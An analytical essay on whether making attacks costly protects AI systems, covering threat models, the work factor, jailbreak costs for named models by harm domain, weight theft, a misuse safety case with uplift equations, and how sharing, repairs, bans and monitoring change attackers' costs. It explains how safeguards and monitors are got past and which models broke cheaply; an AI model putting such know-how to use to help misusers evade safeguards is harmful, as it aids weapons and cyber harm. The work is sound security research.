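# Cost as protection in AI security, and the adversaries who pay anyway

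## What does it mean to rely on cost for protection?

Protection by cost means leaving an attack possible but making it take so much money, time or effort that attackers will fail, give up or go elsewhere. Safes and passwords work this way. A safe-maker promises only that opening the safe takes tools and hours that a thief is unlikely to have. Much of AI security relies on the same approach. Developers of the most capable AI models want to keep some abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, away from people who would misuse them. They have no method that rules out misuse, so they argue, openly or tacitly, that it is too costly for attackers.

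Security specialists generally regard relying on cost for protection as normal. In *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Ben Hayum writes that security aims to make attacks harder, more expensive and riskier, because a sufficiently competent adversary will find a hole in almost any system. He makes an exception for the most determined attackers, who accept severe consequences and will carry on regardless.

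### Threat models

A threat model describes who might attack, with what resources, by what route and for what purpose. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for engineers who design Internet protocols, Rescorla and Korver (2003) gave two reasons for writing one, which are to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope. The exclusions are necessary because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Designers who skip them usually end in deadlock as they try to counter everything at once, according to the textbook chapter *The Internet Threat Model*. In the usual model for the Internet, the attacker can read, delete or forge any message on the network but has not taken over the computers at either end. Such takeovers do happen, but designers leave them out because they are extraordinarily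 hard to defend against.

AI developers have borrowed the practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, in which developers identify possible attackers and their motives, trace the most plausible paths to severe harm, and estimate the damage. They use the results to decide which capabilities need protection and how strong it must be. The stated aim is to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors. These are separate aims, because a capability can be hard to get and still appeal strongly to an attacker.

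A threat model may leave out an attack on the grounds that it is possible but too expensive. That judgement needs an estimate of what the attack costs and another of the adversary's willingness to pay, meaning the most money or time the adversary will spend, or the most risk it will take, on an attempt. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the adversary. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider both the attack and the attacker by asking what it would take to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. To describe that capability, they use five classes of attacker that RAND, an American research organisation, had drawn up earlier.

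Exclusions can also fail because the defender estimated the cost of the wrong route of attack. Hayum's example is Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers at bases thousands of miles inside Russia. Ukraine got around the distance that seemed to protect the aircraft by hiding the drones in freight trucks and having them driven close to the bases. Russia was also limiting its spending, since searching every truck would have been exorbitantly expensive and the threat probably looked remote.

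### Three cases in AI

A developer who relies on cost for protection is relying on the hours it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and on the scarcity of people who can put in those hours. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training and monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen. Getting past the safeguards on biological misuse took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that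 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The second case is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, without safeguards if they prefer. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only for the theft and for running the model. The defender hopes that the theft requires a large, skilled operation. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them slightly easier to notice or block.

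An actor who lacks the best chips, data or methods can try to replicate a capability without a break-in by taking a less efficient route. The efficiency penalty is the factor by which that route costs more than the best one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times the computing power. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. Shah and colleagues consider this a possible way to recreate a model, though they think refusals might limit how well it transfers dangerous abilities in particular. An eightfold penalty would deter most companies but not necessarily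 a government, as Iraq showed when it turned to calutrons, obsolete machines for enriching uranium.

### Three claims that people run together

Calling an attack "too expensive" can mean that the adversary cannot afford it, that the adversary can afford it but would not find it worthwhile, or that the adversary would find it worthwhile but has a cheaper target. People mix up these meanings, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

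Calling an attack unaffordable means that it costs more than the adversary can spend. This doesn't depend on the adversary's motive, so where the claim is true, it is the most reliable of the claims. A lone amateur cannot spend $78 million on a training run, however much he wants to. The claim stops being true if the adversary finds a sponsor or the price falls far enough.

An attack is affordable but not worth it when the adversary could pay for it but expects to gain less than it costs. Hayum gives the example of large-scale fraud against an unemployment insurance scheme. The fraudster has to buy fake identities, forge pay stubs and stay ahead of investigators, and may spend more than the fraud brings in. This reasoning works well for fraudsters because their costs and gains can both be measured in money. It works much less well for an adversary who wants a weapon, revenge or national prestige.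 The defender then has to guess how much the adversary values that goal, and can easily substitute how much the defender would value it.

The best recent figures for the claim about cheaper targets come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. It expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several others.

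Many people could raise $14,000 to jailbreak one of the stronger models, but an attacker who is free to choose has good reason to use another model instead. That gives the developers of the stronger models some protection. It gives the public very little, because the attacker still gets the help. The protection is also temporary, because if the weaker developers improved their safeguards, the attacker would have to decide whether the purpose was worth $14,000.

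An easier target diverts an attacker only if it provides the same thing as the harder one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The ten-minute jailbreaks are no use to someone who wants help with biological misuse.

### Ratios and sums

Many arguments that cost provides protection rely on how many times more an adversary must pay, but even a large multiple can be a sum that some adversaries can easily afford. Suppose the best route to some capability costs $1 million and the only route open to an adversary costs ten times as much. The adversary must then pay $10 million, which would ruin most individuals but is a minor expense for most governments.

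A cost ratio measures how wasteful a route is, but whether the route fits an adversary's budget depends on the absolute amount. The second of AISI's two jailbreaks took about forty times as much expert effort as the first, which is a real achievement for the people who built the safeguards, but it still fitted into one working day. Conversely, a penalty of only 50 per cent on a $200 million training run adds $100 million.

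### What attackers pay with

Money is only one of the costs of an attack. In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) measures attackers by their funding, talent, time and organisational support, and says that motivation or passion can replace funding. For the AI cases, it helps to distinguish five kinds of cost.

- Money pays for computing power, equipment, staff and bribes. It is the easiest cost to estimate and, for a state, often the easiest to bear.
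- Time matters because a slow attack may arrive after the developer has closed the hole or the prize has lost its value. Delay is also useful to everyone else, who can prepare in the meantime.
- Scarce expertise is a separate cost because money buys it only where somebody is willing to sell. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. FAR.AI found that for some models real jailbreaking skill multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.
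- Secrecy is expensive for anyone who must stay hidden. Such an attacker cannot recruit openly or copy terabytes at full speed, and may have to use a worse method because the better one would attract attention.
- Risk of punishment deters people who have something to lose. Hayum's burglar can break one window easily, but a career of it means alarms, police and probably prison.

Safeguards do not raise all five kinds of cost together. Hayum notes that layers of screening around a model make a jailbreak harder and costlier without making punishment any likelier. Shah and colleagues add that AI might lower the risk of being caught by helping wrongdoers evade surveillance, though they think it might equally help the people looking for them. Each kind of cost also matters more to some adversaries than to others. A government may have plenty of money but fear exposure, while a man who expects to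 die in his own attack has little reason to fear prison.

Protection also depends on how often an attacker bears the cost. A fixed cost arises once, to gain an ability, and a marginal cost arises with each further use. Schneider points out that devising an attack may take expensive expertise or secret information, but once it exists, others can package and distribute it so that virtually anyone can launch it. In AISI's comparison, the ten-minute jailbreak was quick because the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour one had to be invented. If its inventor published it, the next user would need minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

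### The work factor

Computer scientists have reasoned about cost in this way for half a century. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers, with eight design principles for secure systems. They added two more from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One was the work factor, which compares the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker.

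Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a four-letter password shows how protection depends on the attacker's resources. With 26 choices for each letter, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate. An attacker with a large computer that tests a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. They had industrial spies and military opponents in mind for this second attacker.

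They also explained where the method fails. The calculation is easy for a password because the attacker's best plan is to try every possible password, and the defender can count how many there are. But attackers get past many protections indirectly, by waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a mistake in how the system was built, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

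Smith (2012), reviewing the principles decades later, found that most practitioners had accepted the work factor and applied it well beyond passwords and encryption keys. He also found that the costs of different kinds of attack "often defy direct comparison". For example, guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server are both trial-and-error searches, but they take quite different amounts of effort. This is a problem for defenders, because an attacker needs only the cheapest way in.

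Finding a jailbreak is a search for a mistake. In AISI's test, one expert took seven hours to find one way through, so the fastest way through should take a comparable expert no longer than that, and possibly much less. FAR.AI's $14,000 is an estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak with one toolkit, and an attacker with a better method might pay less. FAR.AI says its dollar figures represent the difficulty of the search with its own tools and should not be read as market prices. Shah and colleagues try to compensate for the same weakness in their own tests. Since a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do, they propose giving the testers a head start, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately loosened version of them.

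## How does the argument look as a calculation?

An attacker who wants money can compare what an attack costs with what it is likely to bring in. Write p for the chance of success, V for the value of the prize to the attacker and C for the cost of the attempt. The attacker goes ahead if

p × V > C

For example, someone who must spend $14,000 to find a jailbreak for a fraud worth $100,000 can expect to profit only if the fraud has a better than 14 per cent chance of succeeding. Halving the chance of success deters them as much as doubling the cost of the jailbreak.

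C has to include everything the attacker spends. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) counts the cost of finding victims and of turning stolen access into money, and averages the gain over all attacks, including failed ones. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. Such guesses sometimes work, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

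Mass attackers seem to economise in this way. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, assumes that developing an exploit (a working method of using a software flaw) has a large fixed cost. It predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

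The calculation changes when one discovery serves for many attacks. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what an unreported flaw in widely used software is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another:

E = (q × L − k × F) / d

Here q is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, k the chance of conviction, F the punishment expressed in dollars, and d the chance that any one use exposes the flaw and leads to its repair. Suppose a theft succeeds four times in five and brings in $10,000, with a 1 per cent chance of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing $100,000. Each theft is then worth $7,000 on average. If one use in twenty exposes the flaw, the thief can expect twenty thefts, and the flaw is worth $140,000. If one use in ten exposes it, the flaw is worth $70,000. A thief who would have to spend $100,000 to find the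 flaw can expect to profit only in the first case. By the same reasoning, repairing jailbreaks quickly makes them less valuable to attackers, even if they are no harder to find.

Fixed costs also explain why criminals rarely attack programs that have only a handful of users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, so an expensive exploit needs many victims to be profitable. Tailoring an attack to each victim would raise the profit, but it has traditionally taken a lot of human labour, which language models could make cheap.

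The argument depends on the attacker seeking a profit. Herley applies his rule only to attackers who want money, and notes that it constrains nobody if the prize is infinitely valuable or the attack is free. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves, unlike terrorists, will not attack if they expect to lose money.

The calculation also depends on the attacker's attitude to risk. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a rational, risk-neutral attacker, who never spends more than about 37 per cent of the prize's value and spends nothing once the system is secure enough. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) assumes an attacker who enjoys risk. It scales outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then raises them to a power between 8 and 10 to get their utility. At a power of 8, a halfway outcome has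 a utility of 0.5⁸, or 1/256, so the attacker would give up a guaranteed halfway outcome for any chance of the best one above 1 in 256. A risk-neutral attacker would want a chance above 1 in 2. The power is a modelling assumption, but it shows how far a defender could go wrong by assuming that attackers want good odds.

### Budgets, deadlines and experts

Some adversaries work to a fixed budget instead of making the trade-off in the formula. An organisation with a budget of B for one project will proceed if C is no greater than B. The value of the prize matters only to the extent that it persuaded someone to grant the money.

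A large budget may not help an attacker who faces a deadline or a shortage of experts. Suppose an attack needs 2,000 hours of skilled work and $50,000 of equipment, and a group has $1 million but only two people with the skill. At 40 hours a week each, they need 25 weeks. If the developer will close the hole in 12 weeks, the attack fails with most of the money unspent. Another million dollars makes no difference unless the group can use it to hire three more experts. A defender who raises the equipment cost tenfold also gains nothing against this group, which can afford the $500,000.

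*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes of an attacker for describing such limits: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit when they test models before release, and wants them to write these down before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before running a trial.

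### A safety case built on time

Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes does not by itself give a level of risk. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, could quantify how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) set out a way to relate that difficulty to risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. AISI, some of whose researchers co-wrote the paper, presents the method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one path among several.

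The adversary in this safety case is a "novice actor", a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must use expert assessment of the model's capabilities to argue separately that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The calculation excludes well-funded groups and states.

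The calculation begins with the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the chosen route, and red teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each tester's results produce a curve relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban. The developer then combines the results into a function, E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) keeps climbing if every request needs a new jailbreak, but if one universal jailbreak works for all of them, it jumps once and then stays almost flat, because nearly all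 the time goes into finding that jailbreak.

Next comes the time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after the novice has put in a given amount of time, t. There are three versions of it:

- p_none(t) applies if nobody has access to the assistant.
- p_pre(t) applies if novices can use the assistant without safeguards.
- p_post(t) applies if novices can use the assistant with its safeguards in place.

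Experts estimate p_none from what they know of the route to harm, and p_pre with the help of capability tests. The developer derives p_post by shifting p_pre to allow for the time lost to evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected model, so working through r requests takes r/Q days. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day and needs 90 in total. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 with the unprotected model.

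Whether a delay of 60 days prevents harm depends on how long people will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, though they measure it in time. They write it as f_T(t), the probability density of the time that novices will invest, and they take it from a survey of experts. The risk in each situation is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and the integral, taken from zero to infinity, averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. Using p_none in the formula gives the risk without the assistant, R_none, and using p_post gives the risk with the protected assistant, R_post. The uplift, U, is the risk that the assistant adds:

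U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none (equation 2) has a misprint: it uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model, where the definitions require p_none. Anyone who used the equation as printed would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one and conclude that releasing the protected assistant made the world safer.

In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. A novice who finishes the work has a 10 per cent chance of success, and one who gives up has none. The work takes 300 days without AI, 30 days with an unprotected assistant and 90 days with a protected one.

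| Situation | Days needed | Novices who would persist that long | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 1% | $1 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40% | $40 million |
| Protected assistant | 90 | 5% | $5 million |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from $39 million a year to $4 million. (With the misprinted equation, the protected assistant would appear to lower the risk by $35 million.) But if 10 per cent of novices, instead of 5 per cent, would persist for 90 days, the added risk is $9 million. The red team's measurements are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how patient novices are.

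### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some of these assumptions are false, without specifying which, but that a developer can make all six conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least the two weeks that qualify as an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
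3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and simply spend longer on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Some of these are easy to estimate conservatively. For the sixth, the developer can use the largest number of requests per day that could plausibly benefit a novice.

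The second is harder, because a cheaper attack may attract more attackers. If the assistant's reputation raised the number of attempts in the example from ten a year to fifteen, the added risk would be $6.5 million instead of $4 million. Murray, Barrett and colleagues let this number vary in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They multiply the number of actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, and ask experts how AI changes each factor. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. But Murray and colleagues do not link the number of actors to the chance of success, although they would expect better odds to attract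 more people.

The third assumption fails if attackers share the jailbreaks they find.

Because jailbreaks can be shared, the safety case has the developer keep testing after release. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. If the estimated risk is heading for the agreed limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with illustrative settings, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month is enough time to respond. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not prompt any extra attempts. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow for harms that a user could cause within days. They describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters,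 but think it is generally more helpful than no model. Their view of the method seems right to me, since the model at least shows which guess the answer depends on.

### Where the tail decides

Defenders often express the strength of a security measure as a sum of money. *Security Without Detection* (2025), a proposal to protect small networked devices by making attacks expensive, claims to deter adversaries who value the target at less than $10,000. The protection this gives depends on how many adversaries value the target at more than that.

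Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, each with a maximum they would spend. If half would pay more than $1,000 and half would not, their maximums could still be distributed in very different ways.

In one population, willingness to pay follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is $1,000 and the standard deviation is 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, so about two-thirds of people have a limit between $316 and $3,162. The share willing to pay a cost C is 1 − Φ((log₁₀ C − 3) / 0.5), where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

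In the other population, willingness to pay follows a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes. The minimum is $500 and the exponent is 1, so the share willing to pay C is 500/C. Each tenfold increase in cost removes nine-tenths of those who remain.

| Cost of the attack | Still willing (lognormal) | Still willing (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $10,000 | 23 | 50 |
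| $100,000 | 0.03 | 5 |

The two populations differ by a factor of about two at $10,000, which would hardly change a developer's decision, but by a factor of about 160 at $100,000. At that price, one population has 0.03 willing attackers, or roughly one in every thirty populations of this size, and a developer could reasonably call the problem solved. The other has about five, which could be a serious problem.

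Investigators would need a great deal of data to tell which population is the real one. If they learned the true limits of 100 people drawn at random from the Pareto population, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none would pay $100,000. A sample of 100 from the lognormal population would almost certainly contain no one who would pay that much either. Better data on people with small budgets would not show which population is real, because a population can follow one curve for most of its members and another at the top.

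Real evidence is much thinner than this. Murray and colleagues report that there are few data on harm traceable to AI, and that for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper bound. Asking experts only partly solves the problem. They ask each expert for a best guess and a plausible range, but acknowledge that the answers describe uncertainty about the average and miss the full spread of cases. They expect their method to underestimate the total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are not very rare, and they recommend modelling such risks separately.

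None of the three costs would stop a state that wants the capability and has $1 billion to spend on it. With one such state added to the lognormal population, raising the cost from $1,000 to $100,000 reduces the expected number of willing attackers from 501 to 1.03, and the state accounts for 1 of that 1.03. Raising the cost another hundredfold, to $10 million, would make almost no further difference.

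Whether this is a success depends on how much harm each attacker can do. If the state would do no more harm than one individual, total harm has fallen by 99.8 per cent. If it would do a thousand times as much, total harm has fallen by only a third, from 1,500 units to about 1,000.

Harm may also rise with willingness to pay among the individuals, since people who can raise more money can often also organise more help. In the Pareto population, about 450 people have limits between $1,000 and $10,000, 45 have limits between $10,000 and $100,000, and four or five have limits between $100,000 and $1 million. If each tenfold increase in what people would pay goes with a tenfold increase in the harm they could do, each band accounts for the same amount of harm. A defender who prices out the first band removes 90 per cent of the people who would have paid $1,000, but the next band could still do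 as much harm as the first. Ideological groups would add to the upper bands if they accept costs that others refuse.

The state should not dominate every such calculation, because the uplift model counts only the harm that the assistant adds. A state with its own laboratories and specialists may be able to do most of the work without the assistant. Its p_none is then already close to its p_pre, so the uplift is small however much damage the state could do. The uplift could be larger for a state that has money but lacks expertise, because the assistant might supply that expertise. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme has far more than $30,000, so a safety case written for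 novices does not cover it.

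## Whom does an expensive jailbreak stop?

An expensive jailbreak stops people who cannot find one themselves and have nobody to get one from. This group includes many individuals who act alone, but few organised groups and probably no capable government, because breaking the best-defended models has so far taken hours of expert work or some thousands of dollars.

### What jailbreaks cost

AISI's comparison is still the clearest evidence that safeguards can make jailbreaks harder to find. Finding one took ten minutes of expert effort on one model and more than seven hours on the other. But the experts broke both models, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

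Jailbreaking became harder because developers put money and effort into safeguards. More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Resistance also varies widely between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

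FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard prices jailbreaks in dollars. FAR.AI combined more than 60 common techniques into a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and tried them on four models. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain.

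| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

These figures do not match the announcement, which put Grok 4.5 at $58 for every domain tested and $24 for cyber alone. The technical report's figures are safer to use because the report explains how FAR.AI calculated them. They assume that the attacker discards weak candidates early. An attacker who tested every candidate thoroughly would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

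A model "held" if none of the candidates was universal. For models that held, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,200. This figure is a statistical estimate, not the limit of FAR.AI's budget. After 300 failures in a row, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one try in 100 succeeds, so an attacker should expect to need at least 100 tries. FAR.AI applied the same reasoning to spending, so a longer run of failures would have produced a higher figure for the same safeguards. The test also left out whole categories of attack.

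The biology results warrant particular caution. A human check of the automated grader on earlier models found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in the sample. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. FAR.AI thinks that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models, which may well be right, but they do make "none found" weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

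GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks depended heavily on who was testing it. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported. The common techniques FAR.AI tried then failed against the released model, but AISI expected further testing to turn up methods similar to those it had already found.

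Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer figures, but for success rates rather than costs. In its competition of November 2026, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the hardest of 24 models to break and 11.4 per cent against the easiest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average against the first and nine against the second. These are single breaks, which are easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks. Even so, difficulty that hardly slows an expert can stop most people who try. Of the 4,508 participants the tracker counts, only 1,179 ever broke a model, and those people averaged 133 breaks each.

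### Counting computing power

Success rates don't show how much effort an attack took. If a test allows ten attempts, a model that is jailbroken on the tenth scores the same as one jailbroken on the first. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the attacker's effort by the computing power an attack uses, much as cryptographers use the work factor. Its main measure is the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs before it succeeds on half of the harmful requests.

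In tests on ten small open models, the most compute-intensive jailbreak method needed twenty times as much compute against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion, while the least intensive method needed less than three times as much. Within a single model, some categories of harm took about five times as much compute to reach as others. In one family of models, jailbreaks took less compute after later stages of training than after an earlier one, so a developer who tested only the earlier version would have overestimated how well the later ones were protected.

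A common unit makes such comparisons possible, but the sums are tiny. The most expensive method took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. That costs a few cents at ordinary rental prices, and even twenty times as much would be very little. The measure also leaves out human time, which is what AISI counts, and the accounts an attacker would lose to bans. For a well-defended commercial model, these probably burden an attacker more than the computing does.

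### One search, many users

All these figures are for finding a jailbreak, a fixed cost that attackers can share. If 100 people split the cost of a $14,200 search, each would pay $142. If the finder published the jailbreak, nobody else would have to pay for the search.

When each attacker must bear the cost alone, the defender needs to know how many would pay it. But jailbreaks can be shared, so one attacker who pays may be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being willing both to pay for the search and to publish the result. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The others can then use the jailbreak even if they would not have paid to find it.

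Recipients still have some work to do, because not every advertised jailbreak works. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic investigated examples from a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A careful buyer would therefore test a jailbreak before relying on it. FAR.AI's method uses 103 requests to confirm that a candidate is universal, which is little work compared with finding one.

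Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique (discoverability) and how much skill and effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack (ease of weaponisation). Two other scores cover how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. The four scores add up to a provisional rating. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability. If it leaked, that score could rise to the maximum in a day, even though the model had not changed.

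### Making the attacker pay again

Defenders reply that they can make attackers bear the cost repeatedly by fixing the weakness, banning the account and checking the identity of anyone who applies for a new account.

When a developer repairs jailbreaks, attackers have to keep finding new ones. If an attacker needs a model's help for 90 days and the developer finds and fixes each jailbreak after ten, the attacker needs nine jailbreaks. An expert who takes seven hours to find each one would spend 63 hours over the three months, which is inconvenient but manageable. A novice who takes 100 hours would need more than twelve eight-hour days for each one, so they could never keep up with the repairs. Ten such novices who pooled their results would find a new jailbreak every day or two, so fast repairs work best against people who are both unskilled and isolated.

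Sharing a jailbreak has a drawback for attackers, because the developer can more easily notice one that thousands of people use. But the developer may not fix a jailbreak even after it becomes public. FAR.AI found that some techniques that worked in its tests came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

A repair can also burden the defender heavily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened after researchers at Amazon bypassed the cyber safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. On 12 June, after learning of the bypass, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the reported technique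 in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

The new filter also burdens legitimate users by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The security gain was probably small, because Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a repair has worked. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify the final version.

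Bans depend on the attacker having to ask many questions. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 documentation that it worries less about a single harmful answer than about repeated, tailored help, which someone trying to make biological weapons would probably need. In its tests on difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6 per cent of high-risk cyber conversations. If every request had the same independent chance of slipping through, five in a row would get through about once in 2.6 million tries for biology and once in 3,600 for cyber.

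This arithmetic doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, because the chances are no longer independent. If the monitor misses the first request, it will probably miss the rest. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, reasoning that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would face exponentially rising costs. Strictly, the cost would rise in proportion to the number of exchanges, and the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed would fall exponentially, though a jailbreak that works only once would still be of little use for a long project.

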